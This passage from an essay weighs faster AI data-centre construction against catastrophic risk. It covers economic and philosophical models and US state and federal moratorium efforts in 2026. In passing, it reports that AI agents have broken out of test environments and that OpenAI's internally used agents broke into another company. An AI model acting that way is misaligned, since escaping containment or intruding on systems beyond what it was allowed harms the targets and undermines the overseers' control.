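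That assumption also limits how well the table applies to data centres. Jones compares having AI now with never having it, whereas building at the ordinary pace would probably deliver the same AI slightly later. Repeating his calculation for a one-year delay gives much smaller numbers. With γ at 2, infinite consumption and half the mortality, waiting a year loses about 0.7% of the value of the future with AI, because people still live through that year and get the AI afterwards. Getting AI a year sooner therefore justifies an added risk of up to about 0.7%, rather than 30%, and getting it a month sooner justifies about 0.06%.

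Jones himself mentions two other limits. His model leaves out the option of delaying AI while researchers make it safer. Houlden's extension of the model, corrected in August 2025, allows for pauses, and under certain assumptions some delay is best. Jones's model also treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population, because each person's chance of dying is the same. Many people think extinction is worse, and on their view the acceptable risks should be lower.

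### Acemoglu and Lensman on slower adoption

In Jones's single gamble, society has to accept or refuse AI without learning anything more about it. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) studies what happens when society can learn about the risks over time. In its model, each sector of the economy can adopt a new technology that is more productive than the old one but may turn out to be harmful.

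Waiting is valuable because people learn more about the risk in the meantime. In an invented example, a technology has a 20% chance of being dangerous, and if it is, there is a 10% chance each year of a disaster that reveals the danger. After ten years without a disaster, the chance that the technology is dangerous has fallen to about 8%. A government that had kept it out of the most vulnerable sectors could then let it in with more confidence. If the disaster had happened in the third year, those sectors would have escaped it.

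Acemoglu and Lensman find that adoption should be gradual, usually starting slowly and then speeding up. They also find, paradoxically, that a technology that improves faster should spread more slowly if the possible damage is large and proportional to its productivity. A more productive system does more good in each sector, but it also does more harm if it goes wrong, and society gains more from learning about that risk before adopting it widely.

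Without regulation, companies would adopt AI too quickly because they don't pay for all the damage they might cause. Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI* reports that the best policy in an economic model could combine a tax on machine learning with restrictions on particular sectors. A uniform rule helps but generally isn't enough, because some sectors could do much more harm than others.

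This result concerns where people use a technology. For example, a hospital could adopt mammography software quickly while a government kept similar methods out of the electricity grid. The result gives no break-even probability for extinction and doesn't directly determine how fast companies should build data centres. Like the argument that AI is a normal technology, the model is also less useful for a disaster inside a developer's own laboratory. If people can discover the dangers only by using the technology, slower adoption also slows learning, which weakens the case for waiting.

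### Bostrom on when to launch superintelligence

Bostrom gives the fullest version of the argument that AI should come soon because people are dying without it. He compares superintelligence to a risky operation for someone with a fatal heart condition. Refusing it is also dangerous, so the patient should ask which choice offers the longer and better life.

His first calculation compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. He assumes that people now have an average of 40 years left. If AI could keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400 years left. If x is the chance that AI kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, so x can be as high as 97%. If AI added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

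This shows what would raise average life expectancy, not what a government should accept. The average can rise even if most people are worse off. If the launch killed 96% of people and the rest lived for 1,400 years, the average would be 56 years, above the present 40. Bostrom's later models include some factors that the first model omits, such as the possibility of waiting while AI becomes safer.

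In the simplest timing model, the risk at launch starts at p₀ and falls at a rate r each year, while people die at a yearly rate m₀ before the launch and m₁ after a successful one. The best time to wait is

t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)],

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. With Bostrom's death rates, 1/40 and 1/1,400, and safety work that removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the best choice is to launch at once if the initial risk is below about 19%. At 50%, it is to wait a little over nine years. Very fast safety progress makes a long wait unnecessary, and very slow progress makes it pointless, so the longest waits come in between.

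The formula's death rate deserves more attention than its 1,400 years. A yearly rate of 1/40 would mean about 205 million deaths a year in a world of 8.2 billion people, more than three times the actual 62 million. The figures differ because Bostrom spreads people's risk of death evenly over their remaining years, while the actual risk rises with age. His rate is reasonable for comparing AI with never having it, but it greatly overstates how many people would die during a short delay. With the actual death rate, waiting becomes worthwhile once the initial risk of catastrophe exceeds about 6%. At a risk of 10%, the best wait is nearly five years, compared with zero under Bostrom's rate.

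Bostrom tests several other changes. Valuing the near future more than the distant future usually favours a later launch, because the extra centuries of life count for less. If life after the launch would also be much better, this preference can favour an earlier launch. Being reluctant to risk one's current life for a longer one favours waiting somewhat longer. Prioritising the worst-off favours speed, since old, sick and poor people have less to lose and may not live long enough to benefit from a delay.

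Bostrom's most relevant model for data centres divides the wait into two periods. In the first, developers are still working towards a system capable of superintelligence. In the second, they have the system but haven't fully deployed it. He expects safety research to go fastest in the first weeks and months of the second period, when researchers can test the actual system and use it to help them, and to slow down after about another year. A month of delay early in the second period therefore improves safety more than a month of delay now. In many versions of the model, the best plan, which Bostrom summarises as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to speed up development and then pause for months or a few years.

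The argument supports faster construction, but only if the pause follows. Bostrom observes that the leading developer is only a few months ahead, which leaves it little time to pause alone. If competition forced the leader to deploy at once, faster construction would bring the danger forward without allowing the most productive period of safety work. He also stresses that nobody fully controls the timing and that his analysis doesn't by itself justify any particular policy.

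Critics think that readers will ignore that caution. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, treats the paper as a case for accelerating AI, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. A LessWrong commenter, in *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, accepts the calculation but objects that it assumes away almost all the moral and practical problems. The largest omission is future people, whom Bostrom deliberately leaves out by counting only those already alive. In 2003 he had argued from an impersonal view, which does count future people, that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely.

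## Objections to deciding by expected value

The comparisons of lives saved with lives at risk all use expected value, which weights each outcome by its probability. Supporters of faster building can object that any disaster will outweigh the benefits if someone describes it as large enough, and that researchers have measured the benefits but only guessed at the risk. Critics can object that totals don't show who gains and who bears the risk. Philosophers take all of these objections seriously. The general form of the method is expected utility theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) calls the prevailing theory of rational choice. The entry lists unbounded value, imprecise probabilities and aversion to risk among the main challenges to the theory.

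### Pascal's mugging

*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) describes a mugger without a gun who asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to use magic to reward him the next day. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger will deliver at one in 10 quadrillion. The money in the wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, so the mugger offers him 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days. Pascal always maximises expected value, so he hands over the wallet, giving up one happy day for an expected gain of 100. If Pascal had named a lower probability, the mugger could have promised more. Eliezer Yudkowsky named the problem in 2007.

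Some people think that warnings about AI work in the same way. Smith, in *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk*, gives a version closer to those warnings, in which a stranger threatens to order a nuclear strike unless he gets the wallet. If the chance that he can do it is one in a billion and the war would kill several billion people, refusing would cause several deaths in expectation. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, the mugger is in a pub and wants a pint of beer. He relies only on plausible facts about the long-term future and on the tiny chance that an everyday action affects humanity's survival.

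Pascal's mugging works only if the stakes can grow without limit. If only the 8.2 billion people now alive count, a one-in-10-quadrillion chance of extinction is an expected loss of less than a millionth of a life, and nobody would give up a pint to avoid it. *Some thoughts on fanaticism*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes an estimate of 10^24 future beings. If they count in full, the same chance of losing them all is an expected loss of 100 million lives. Critics of the buildout who rest their case on people alive today are therefore much less vulnerable to this objection than those who rest it on the distant future.

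### Ignoring very small probabilities

Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, proposes treating very small probabilities as zero, however much is at stake. Otherwise, he argues, people who maximise expected utility will sometimes needlessly end up poor and close to death. Most people already ignore small probabilities in a similar way. Smith gives the example of driving to the shops for a missing ingredient without considering the chance of killing someone on the way.

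The proposal needs a cut-off below which risks can be ignored. Kosonen (2023) examines the consequences of adopting one in *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future*. According to an online *Summary* of her paper, the French naturalist Buffon suggested 1 in 10,000, the chance that a 56-year-old would die on a given day, because most people ignore that risk. Condorcet suggested 1 in 144,768 for similar reasons, and Monton thinks the choice is subjective within reason. The estimates of the marginal risk from faster building that seem easiest to defend are between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000, so neither cut-off would exclude them. A supporter who puts the risk at 1 in 100,000 could ignore it under Buffon's cut-off but not under Condorcet's.

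Supporters would also have to ignore small probabilities that favour their own side. Buffon's cut-off would exclude a reduction of 1 in 20,000 in the chance of a great war. It would also exclude the most favourable estimate of the reduction in existential risk from faster building, which was 0.006 percentage points, or about 1 in 17,000.

Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, describe a deeper problem. A dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9%, then for one that gives 100 years with a probability of about 99.8%, and so on. Each swap looks like an improvement, because it multiplies the years by ten and lowers the probability by only a thousandth of its value. After 50,000 swaps, the person dies that night, holding a ticket for 10^50,000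 years that had less than one chance in 10^21 of working.

Someone who used Buffon's cut-off of 1 in 10,000 would refuse the 9,206th swap, which takes the probability of surviving the night below that level. This is odd, because the swap is as good as the one before it, offering ten times as many years at almost the same probability. Refusing also comes too late to help, since a person who has made 9,205 swaps will almost certainly die that night anyway.

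Beckstead and Thomas show that every theory of how to value gambles is reckless, timid or non-transitive. Under a reckless theory, it is worth giving up any certain good for a tiny chance of something vastly better. Under a timid theory, it can be right to pass up an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny drop in the probability of a good outcome. Under a non-transitive theory, A can rank above B and B above C without A ranking above C. Expected value is reckless if there is no limit to how valuable an outcome can be, and ignoring probabilities below a cut-off is timid.

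Timidity can lead to strange decisions about disasters too. Suppose a government that ignores any risk below 1 in 10,000 faces a 1-in-9,999 chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people. It could replace this with a 1-in-10,001 chance of an accident that kills everyone. Under its rule it should make the switch, because the second risk counts as zero.

Ignoring risks below a probability cut-off also gives different answers depending on how finely someone describes a risk. Kosonen points out that extinction by an asteroid on 4 January 2055 is far below any threshold, while extinction by a pandemic this century may be above it. Tail discounting tries to fix this by ranking outcomes from worst to best and ignoring only the extremes at each end. But Kosonen thinks extinction might not be extreme enough to ignore, since a future full of suffering would be worse and is not wildly improbable. *A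 dilemma for Nicolausian discounting* argues that any procedure for choosing which small probabilities to ignore either produces verdicts as extreme as those it was meant to avoid or leads to circular preferences.

These difficulties make it hard to dismiss a risk only because it is small. They don't show that deciding by expected value is right, since a person who does so consistently takes all 50,000 swaps.

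### Is the risk from AI that small?

Most experts report a total risk far above the tiny probabilities in Pascal's mugging. The median AI researcher most recently put it at 10%, and the median forecast was 2% even if AI progress is slow. Someone who finds these figures absurdly high disagrees about the evidence, which a theory of tiny probabilities can't resolve.

The added risk from building faster is smaller. An estimate based on the typical survey answer puts it at about 0.08 percentage points, or 1 in 1,250, for a month's acceleration. That is still about eight trillion times the probability that Pascal gave the mugger. The evidence is also better, since AI agents have already broken out of test environments, while the mugger offers only his word. The estimate may still be inaccurate, but governments routinely regulate this kind of risk.

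The risk from a single data centre is even smaller, which makes the objection more useful to supporters. If acceleration means 100 extra sites and each contributes equally, one site adds a risk of 1 in 125,000. With 1,000 sites, each would add a risk of 1 in 1.25 million, which is below both cut-offs.

### One site and the whole programme

Judging each site alone can lead people to approve a programme that nobody would accept as a whole. The table uses a hypothetical programme of 100 sites that saves 10,000 lives and adds a 1 in 1,250 risk of extinction, with both spread evenly across the sites.

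| | One site | All 100 sites |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 100 | 10,000 |
| Added risk of extinction | 1 in 125,000 | 1 in 1,250 |
| Expected deaths | 65,600 | 6.56 million |
| Decision when ignoring risks below 1 in 10,000 | Approve | Reject |
| Decision by expected value | Reject | Reject |

A regulator who ignores risks below 1 in 10,000 approves the first site because it saves 100 lives and its risk is treated as zero, then approves the other 99 for the same reason. Together, the 100 sites add a risk that the regulator would have refused in a single decision. Someone who used expected value would reject each site and the whole programme, so the cut-off causes the inconsistency.

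*Some thoughts on fanaticism* uses seat belts to illustrate the same problem. The chance of dying on a 500-mile drive is about one in a million, so the chance on any single mile is far too small to notice. A driver who considered each mile separately might never wear a seat belt, even though the lifetime odds of dying in a car crash are about 1 in 100. The essay follows Monton in proposing that the driver evaluate the habit of wearing a seat belt rather than the risk on each mile.

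Kosonen describes a case in which many people could each launch a defence against an approaching asteroid. Each defence is cheap but very unlikely to work. In an example with invented figures, each interceptor has a 1-in-20,000 chance of stopping the asteroid. Nobody who ignores small probabilities would launch one, but if 100,000 people each did, the chance that at least one worked would be over 99%. Kosonen thinks we plausibly ought to consider what the whole group can achieve.

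A commenter on the summary objects that a person can choose only among their own options and can't control what the group does. This is a fair objection when a donor or a town council is deciding, but a weak one when a national government is, because it can set the rules for all 100 sites at once. Acceleration is a national policy, so its supporters can't defend it by pointing out how little risk comes from each building.

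A council can also make the wrong decision for the country even when it considers every effect of that decision. Suppose that every developer who is refused permission builds in the next county instead. Refusal then removes almost none of the global risk, and a council that approves the site for the tax revenue is right about the effects of its own decision. If every council reasons this way, all the sites go ahead, even if every council would have preferred a national limit.

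Assessing each site separately can also exaggerate the benefits. Around 20 chips could process all the mammograms in the United States, so each of 100 developers could truthfully offer to process them all. If every developer did so in its application, the same benefit would be counted 100 times.

### Low probabilities and unknown probabilities

People who call the risk from AI speculative may mean that it is improbable or that nobody knows how probable it is. Rethink Priorities' *An epistemic defense of rounding down* distinguishes these claims. A roulette player at a well-run casino knows that the ball has a 1-in-38 chance of landing on 12, but someone who is unsure what the world is like is also unsure which model of it to use. Researchers' estimates of the risk from AI have ranged from 0% to 100%, which suggests that they are using different models.

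A probability isn't low just because it is poorly known. Suppose someone thinks the marginal risk is equally likely to be 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a million. The average is about 1 in 2,000, which is still half the higher figure. The average falls below 1 in 820,000, the break-even probability for saving 10,000 lives, only if the person gives the higher figure less than about a 1 in 4,500 chance of being right. Few people who have looked at the evidence could honestly claim to be that sure the higher figure is wrong.

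Some philosophers think a person with so little evidence shouldn't average the estimates, because the weights would be as arbitrary as the estimates themselves. They think it is more honest to keep a range. For instance, if building faster adds a risk of extinction between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 100, the expected deaths are between 82,000 and 82 million. Saving 10,000 lives through better screening and earlier drugs wouldn't outweigh those deaths anywhere in the range. But if AI could prevent nearly all deaths, getting it a month sooner would save about 5 million people, which is within the range, so the comparison doesn't settle whether to build faster. A supporter who thinks that building faster may also lower the risk can extend the range below zero, and then even saving 10,000 lives might be enough.

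The contrast between measured benefits and a conjectured risk is also weaker than it sounds, because no trial has measured how many deaths AI screening prevents, and nobody has measured deterrence at all.

### Weitzman's dismal theorem

In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the economist Martin Weitzman argues that poor knowledge of a probability can itself be a reason for more caution. He starts from a rough reading of 22 studies of how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide, then allows for further warming as thawing ground releases gas. He puts the chance of warming eventually exceeding 10°C at about 5%, and 20°C at about 1%, but calls these numbers unbelievably crude. His argument depends mainly on why nobody can improve them much. Past experience contains almost no information about events so far outside it.

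Someone who is unsure how widely outcomes vary should consider extreme outcomes more likely. For example, a person who estimates the spread of human heights from ten people should expect very tall people to be more common than that estimate implies, because the sample may have understated the spread. This uncertainty gives the probability curve a fat tail, which means that the chance of an outcome falls more slowly than exponentially as the outcome gets more extreme.

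Fat tails matter because a poor society values an extra dollar much more than a rich one does. If γ, which measures this effect, is 2, each halving of consumption makes an extra dollar four times as valuable. If each further halving is a fifth as likely as the one before, it adds four-fifths as much to the dollar's expected value, and the total is finite. If each is half as likely, it adds twice as much, and the total is infinite. With a fat tail, the total is infinite for any positive γ, because the probabilities eventually fall too slowly to offset the rising value of the dollar.

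Taken literally, this result, called the dismal theorem, implies that society should give up almost anything today to have slightly more in the worst future, and ordinary cost-benefit analysis breaks down. Weitzman avoids the infinity by putting a finite monetary value on the end of civilisation, similar to the value of a statistical life. The recommendation then depends heavily on that value, about which economists know very little. Nordhaus (2010) replies that the theorem holds only under limited conditions on the structure of uncertainty and people's risk aversion.

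The theorem helps critics of the buildout less than it may seem to. If only living people count, even extinction would kill no more than 8.2 billion, so the expected loss is finite and calculations in terms of lives still work. The theorem is more relevant to people who give future generations full weight, since they have no obvious limit on how many lives to count. Weitzman's broader warning applies to everyone, because an analyst who omits the worst cases for lack of data may omit most of the expected loss.

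### Planning for the worst case

If nobody knows the probabilities, one alternative is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, a rule called maximin. Applying it to every decision would be absurd, because it would rule out even crossing a road. In *A core precautionary principle*, Gardiner (2006) limits the rule to the conditions under which the philosopher John Rawls thought it made sense. The decision-makers must have no reliable probabilities, care little about gains beyond the minimum the cautious option guarantees, and find the possible outcomes of the other options unacceptable. Gardiner adds that the bad outcomes must be realistic, which excludes the mugger's claim to have magic powers.

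Building faster to make scans cheaper comes fairly close to meeting these conditions, because the probabilities are unreliable and a rich country can do without slightly cheaper mammograms. Building faster to cure diseases does not, because a patient who will die without a new drug cares a great deal about gains above the minimum. Defence doesn't fit well either, since losing a war could also be unacceptable.

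Maximin also gives no reason to prefer building at the ordinary pace over building faster, because extinction is possible either way and so both policies have the same worst outcome. It could support a halt that removed the danger altogether, but it can't help judge a smaller change, because that depends on how likely extinction is and maximin ignores probabilities.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein rejects strong forms of precaution because they forbid every choice. They would rule out building data centres because of a possible catastrophe, and also rule out not building them because AI might have stopped a pandemic. In *Worst-Case Scenarios* (2007), he develops a more modest catastrophic harm precautionary principle, under which governments should give an improbable catastrophe its full expected value, because people tend to neglect dangers they can't picture. That value should include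 the panic and economic collapse that might follow. Governments may also reasonably pay extra for a margin of safety, as people do when they buy insurance, but they have to count the costs and dangers of the precaution itself.

Sunstein's principle therefore adjusts the expected-value comparison instead of replacing it. If a country applied a 50% premium to catastrophic losses, the break-even probability for the 10,000 lives would fall by a third, from 1 in 820,000 to 1 in 1.23 million. Supporters of building faster can still argue that delay is the greater danger, but they have to estimate how likely the dangers of delay are and how much building faster would reduce them, just as they ask their opponents to support their case with estimates.

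Philosophers disagree about what justifies this extra caution. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) argues that Gardiner's single principle doesn't match people's intuitions, and that a handful of different practices in navigation match them better. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) finds risk aversion a better foundation than dislike of unknown probabilities. Beckstead and Thomas describe a theory of risk aversion that gives extra weight to a gamble's worse outcomes. A simple version squares the probability of avoiding the bad outcome, so a 1-in-10,000 chance of disaster counts as roughly 1 in 5,000.

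Zhao, in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, argues against adjusting for risk. Over a long series of decisions, good and bad luck tend to even out, so all but the most risk-averse people would prefer to choose the highest expected value every time. This argument is persuasive for hospital budgets and road safety, but much less so for extinction, which would leave no later decisions to make up for the loss.

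### Who gains and who bears the risk

Expected value adds up gains and losses without regard to whose they are. A policy that gave a million people a slightly cheaper scan and killed one person could have a positive expected value if the total benefit of the cheaper scans were large enough. Contractualists think this is the wrong way to decide. In T. M. Scanlon's version, an action is wrong if every principle that would allow it could reasonably be rejected by someone. Scanlon compares each person's complaint with other people's one at a time, so many small gains can't be added together to outweigh one person's death.

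Risk makes this difficult because nobody knows in advance who will die. On the ex post view, a person's death counts in full however unlikely it was. Taken strictly, this view would forbid many ordinary activities. Smith gives the example of driving to a pharmacy to get painkillers for a friend with a headache, which slightly risks killing a stranger. It would also forbid building AI data centres at any pace.

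The philosopher Johann Frick defends the ex ante view in *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015). On this view, each person's complaint depends on their chance of harm when the decision is made. Frick imagines a million children who will all die from a virus unless they are treated. One vaccine would certainly save every child but leave each with a paralysed leg. Another would give each child a 999-in-1,000 chance of full recovery and a 1-in-1,000 chance of death. If doctors use the second vaccine, about 1,000 children will die, yet it may still be the better prospect for each child. If so, doctors could justify it to each of them.

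The vaccine case works because the same children face the risk and stand to gain. Very few people are in that position with data centres. Suppose building faster prevents 110 deaths in the United States, the highest estimate for earlier AI screening. At roughly 40 million mammograms a year, that is about one death prevented for every 360,000 mammograms. For a woman who has one a year, this benefit is much smaller than an added risk of 1 in 10,000. She could therefore reject the policy even though she is one of the patients it is supposed to help.

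Someone with a fatal disease may have the opposite complaint. If faster building gave that patient even a 1% chance of receiving a cure in time, the gain would far exceed the added risk of 0.08%. If AI could prevent nearly all deaths, faster building would also be good for old people, but bad for children. An 80-year-old has roughly a 0.4% chance of dying in any given month, about five times the added risk, while a ten-year-old's chance is about a hundredth of the added risk.

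Contractualism can also favour older people over children. If a successful AI would give everyone another 1,400 years (Bostrom's figure), the 80-year-old would lose about 4.7 expected years from a month's delay, while the child would lose about 1.1 from a month's acceleration, so the 80-year-old has the larger complaint. Supporters of speed can therefore appeal to fairness as well as to total expected benefits, but only if they expect AI to end ageing.

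Host communities bear local burdens such as noise and higher electricity bills. Schneier and Sanders, in *AI Data Centers and the Concentration of Wealth*, argue that these communities get little in return because data centres create very few jobs, and that this helps explain why opposition seems to be fiercest in poorer areas. Officials in Saline Township, Michigan, which has about 3,000 residents, voted to reject a site backed by OpenAI and Oracle, but the developers sued and obtained a settlement that let them build. A settlement reached under pressure from a lawsuit is weak evidence that residents think the bargain is fair. Still, money can compensate people for noise and higher bills, but not for a catastrophe that kills everyone.

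About 96% of the people who would die in an extinction live outside the United States and have no vote on American permits. Some would benefit from new drugs or cheaper software, but a farmer in a country with few X-ray machines would get little from either for many years. On the ex ante view, that farmer could reasonably ask why Americans may add to the danger without offering something in return.

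A larger stock of weapons puts some people, such as a family living beside a likely target, at much higher risk than others. Deterrence that mainly protects another country does not compensate that family. But the family's complaint isn't always decisive. If the same weapons would stop an invader from killing another family, that family would have an about equally serious complaint against not making them, and a contractualist has to decide whether the number of people on each side should break the tie.

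Contractualism is hard to apply to future people. Someone who never exists because humanity died out can't complain, so the theory gives extinction less weight than the impersonal view does. People living under a permanent AI-backed dictatorship could complain, but a different policy might have led to different people being born, in which case the chosen policy made none of them worse off. Critics who care most about the distant future therefore have reason to keep some form of expected value, even if they dislike how it treats people alive today.

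### A town asked to approve a site

Suppose a developer asks a town of 10,000 people to approve a 200-megawatt data centre. A hospital group wants 100 kilowatts of it, or 0.05%, to read scans and store records. A company that trains frontier models would lease the rest. The developer offers $15 million a year in tax, or $1,500 per resident. The hospital group expects its software to save five residents over the life of the site. The site is one of the 100 in the earlier example, so it adds a 1-in-125,000 risk of extinction.

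The calculation supports approval if the council counts only deaths in the town, but refusal if it counts deaths worldwide. Among the town's residents, the risk amounts to 0.08 expected deaths, compared with five lives saved. At the American value of a statistical life, $11.8 million, each resident's extra risk is worth about $94, which the tax revenue covers in less than a month. Worldwide, the expected loss is 65,600 lives.

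A council that ignored small probabilities would need to choose a cut-off. The risk is below Buffon's cut-off of 1 in 10,000, so the council could ignore it, but it is just above Condorcet's 1 in 144,768. The developer could get under Condorcet's figure by applying separately for two 100-megawatt buildings, each with a risk of 1 in 250,000, so the cut-off would do little to limit the total risk.

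The council could instead ask what its own decision would change. If the developer has a three-in-four chance of building elsewhere after a refusal, refusing removes a risk of only 1 in 500,000, which still amounts to 16,400 expected lives. If the developer is certain to build elsewhere, refusing removes no catastrophic risk, and the council can decide based on noise, water and tax alone.

The hospital could save the five lives even if the council rejected the site, because the software needs so little computing that the hospital could rent enough from another site for a few cents a scan. Councillors who distrust speculation might say that the hospital's benefit is real and the catastrophe isn't, but that benefit wouldn't then depend on their vote. The tax revenue would remain a real benefit of approval, and the catastrophic risk would come almost entirely from the other 99.95% of the site.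 Maximin wouldn't help the councillors choose, since humanity could die out whichever way they voted. Sunstein's principle would at least require them to count the risk and ask what it would cost to reduce.

The uneven split of benefits and harms is a problem even within the town. A household beside the cooling equipment hears it every night, while the owner of a large property on the far side gets the biggest tax cut. The developer could pay the household to move or insulate its house. A majority vote wouldn't prove that the household had agreed to the data centre, but a good enough offer might persuade it to.

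No similar offer could be made to everyone else. Paying each of the world's 8.2 billion people $94 for the added risk would cost about $770 billion, far more than a single data centre could earn. The residents can accept the risk only for themselves, not for people in Lagos or Jakarta, who were never asked and would receive none of the tax. Refusing the site would do little for those people, though, if the next town accepted it.

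## Ways to keep the benefits with less added risk

Premise 5 is that no other policy keeps most of the benefits of faster building at less risk. This looks false for mammograms and artillery shells, because neither needs much computing and building at the current pace would lose very little. The premise is more plausible for new drugs, which may depend on frontier models that nobody has trained yet. The table compares five policies with acceleration. Its risk column covers only the risk that acceleration would add.

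| Policy | Benefits kept | Effect on the added risk | Who could enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium on new sites | Screening and factory software, with some drugs later | Removes it, unless the building moves elsewhere | Permit offices and the Energy Department |
| Faster permits in return for safety duties | Nearly all | Depends on the duties | Agencies that grant permits or federal land |
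| Compute reserved for medicine, science or defence | Screening, factory software and university research | Removes none by itself | Whoever runs the reserved computers |
| Limits on frontier training | Whatever existing and specialised models can do | Removes most of it, if officials can detect the training | National governments, using cloud companies' records |
| Removing obstacles other than computing | Screening and factory output, possibly sooner | Removes it, if done instead of acceleration | Health regulators, states and Congress |

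### The federal moratorium bill

U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* in March 2026, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a House version in June. The bill would ban building AI data centres and upgrading existing ones. It covers any site used to develop or run AI models "at scale", a phrase it doesn't define, and any site above 20 megawatts that has the dense power supply or liquid cooling typical of AI chips.

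The moratorium would last until Congress passed laws that met many conditions. The laws would have to require federal officials to approve AI products as safe before release, and ensure that workers share in the economic gains. They would also have to prevent new data centres from raising electricity bills, harming the environment or receiving subsidies, and allow affected communities to refuse them. One of the laws would have to explicitly end the moratorium.

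The U.S. Senate text has no exemption for medicine or defence. Existing sites could keep running, so hospitals could still rent the few chips needed for mammogram screening. But the "at scale" test has no minimum size, so a hospital chain might need a lawyer to find out whether it could build its own small computing centre.

The bill is stricter than an ordinary building moratorium because it also bans upgrades, which would stop owners from fitting faster chips in existing data centres. Developers could still train new frontier models on the chips they have, including those now used for customers' work. The safety condition requires approval before release, so it would not cover a model that a company uses only internally, as OpenAI was doing when its agents broke into another company.

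To stop construction from moving abroad, the bill would ban exports of computing hardware for AI data centres to countries without comparable laws. That would block one way around the restrictions, but it would also deny the hardware to allied countries that had not passed similar laws.

The bill has made little progress. At the end of August, LegiScan's page on the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) showed no action since its referral to the Senate Commerce Committee. Frank Pallone, the top Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, came out for a national moratorium in June, according to *Pallone calls for national data center moratorium* (Siegel, 2026). A week later, his committee was preparing to vote on data-centre energy legislation that did not include a moratorium, according to *Data center moratorium still has few takers on Capitol Hill* (Siegel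 and Portuondo, 2026).

Democrats then won both chambers in November, and on 17 November a group of current and incoming House members urged Congress to pass the bill, according to Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026). Bills lapse when a new Congress begins in January, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, give the Democrats at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Overriding a veto by President Trump would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, and many Democrats have not supported a moratorium.

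Supporters also want the bill for different reasons. Sanders's office presents it as a pause for "the safety of humanity" in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*. Representative Chellie Pingree of Maine spoke on 17 November about electricity prices, the grid, air and water. If Congress dealt with her complaints, the coalition might lose interest in the conditions about catastrophic risk.

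Opponents of a moratorium make two main objections, both reported in the Los Angeles Times article *Lawmakers push a bill to impose an AI data center moratorium* (2026). Senator John Fetterman, a Pennsylvania Democrat, said he would not help hand China the lead in AI. The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, warned that a moratorium would slow critical services and listed telehealth among the things data centres support. The second objection is weak for scans but stronger for ordinary online services, because the 20-megawatt test depends on a site's equipment, not how its owner uses it.

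### New York and Maine

New York was the first state to impose a pause. Governor Kathy Hochul's order of 14 July 2026 stops the state's environmental agency from processing certain permits for data centres that can draw 50 megawatts or more. It exempts sites used mainly for manufacturing, research, education or medical care, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause* (2026). Anyone who argues that the pause will delay medical scans or factory output therefore has to explain why exempt sites would not be enough.

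Hochul said the pause would last up to a year, but her order keeps it in force until officials finish an environmental study and sets no deadline for that study. Projects that need only local permits can go ahead. The study covers energy, water, air quality, noise and the effects on disadvantaged communities, so it should help New York build data centres with less local harm, but it won't show whether frontier models are becoming dangerous. Hochul also created an office that will start by giving developers a way to report serious AI safety incidents, according to WXXI News' *Hochul order puts large data centers on hold in NY* (2026), but the end of the pause doesn't depend on what that office learns.

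The state legislature had already passed a stricter bill on 4 June, by 44 votes to 16 in the Senate and 102 to 39 in the Assembly, according to Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium* (2026). For a year, the bill would stop certain permits for sites above 20 megawatts. Hochul had neither signed nor vetoed it by 23 November and has until the end of the year to decide, according to WXXI News' *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* (2026).

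A pause in one state does little about catastrophic risk if developers move to another, because a frontier model trained in Ohio is as dangerous to New Yorkers as one trained in Buffalo. Tech:NYC, a trade group whose members include Meta and Google, warned of such a move in WXXI News' *Hochul draws cheers, jeers over statewide data center moratorium* (2026). The group has an interest in saying so, but the warning is believable. Wider action would make moving harder. At least 15 other states are considering a ban or pause, according to WXXI News' *Gov. Hochul once resisted a data center pause* (2026).

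Maine came close to acting first when its legislature passed LD 307, a bill to block data centres above 20 megawatts until November 2027 while a state council studied them. Governor Janet Mills vetoed it in April 2026, and earlier votes on the bill had fallen short of the two-thirds needed to override her (NEPM, *'Incredibly disappointed'*, 2026). Mills said she supported a temporary moratorium and would have signed the bill if it had exempted a $550 million project at a closed paper mill in the town of Jay.

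Governor Mills's reasons were jobs and tax revenue in a town that had lost its main employer. Those are sensible grounds for judging local effects, but exempting a site because people like it has nothing to do with which models will run there. In the same announcement, *Governor Mills Announces Decision on LD 307* (Office of Governor Janet Mills), she said she had signed another law that excludes data centres from the state's business tax incentives. Withdrawing a subsidy slows building slightly without banning anything, and it is about as close as a state can get to not influencing the pace.

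### Faster permits in return for safety duties

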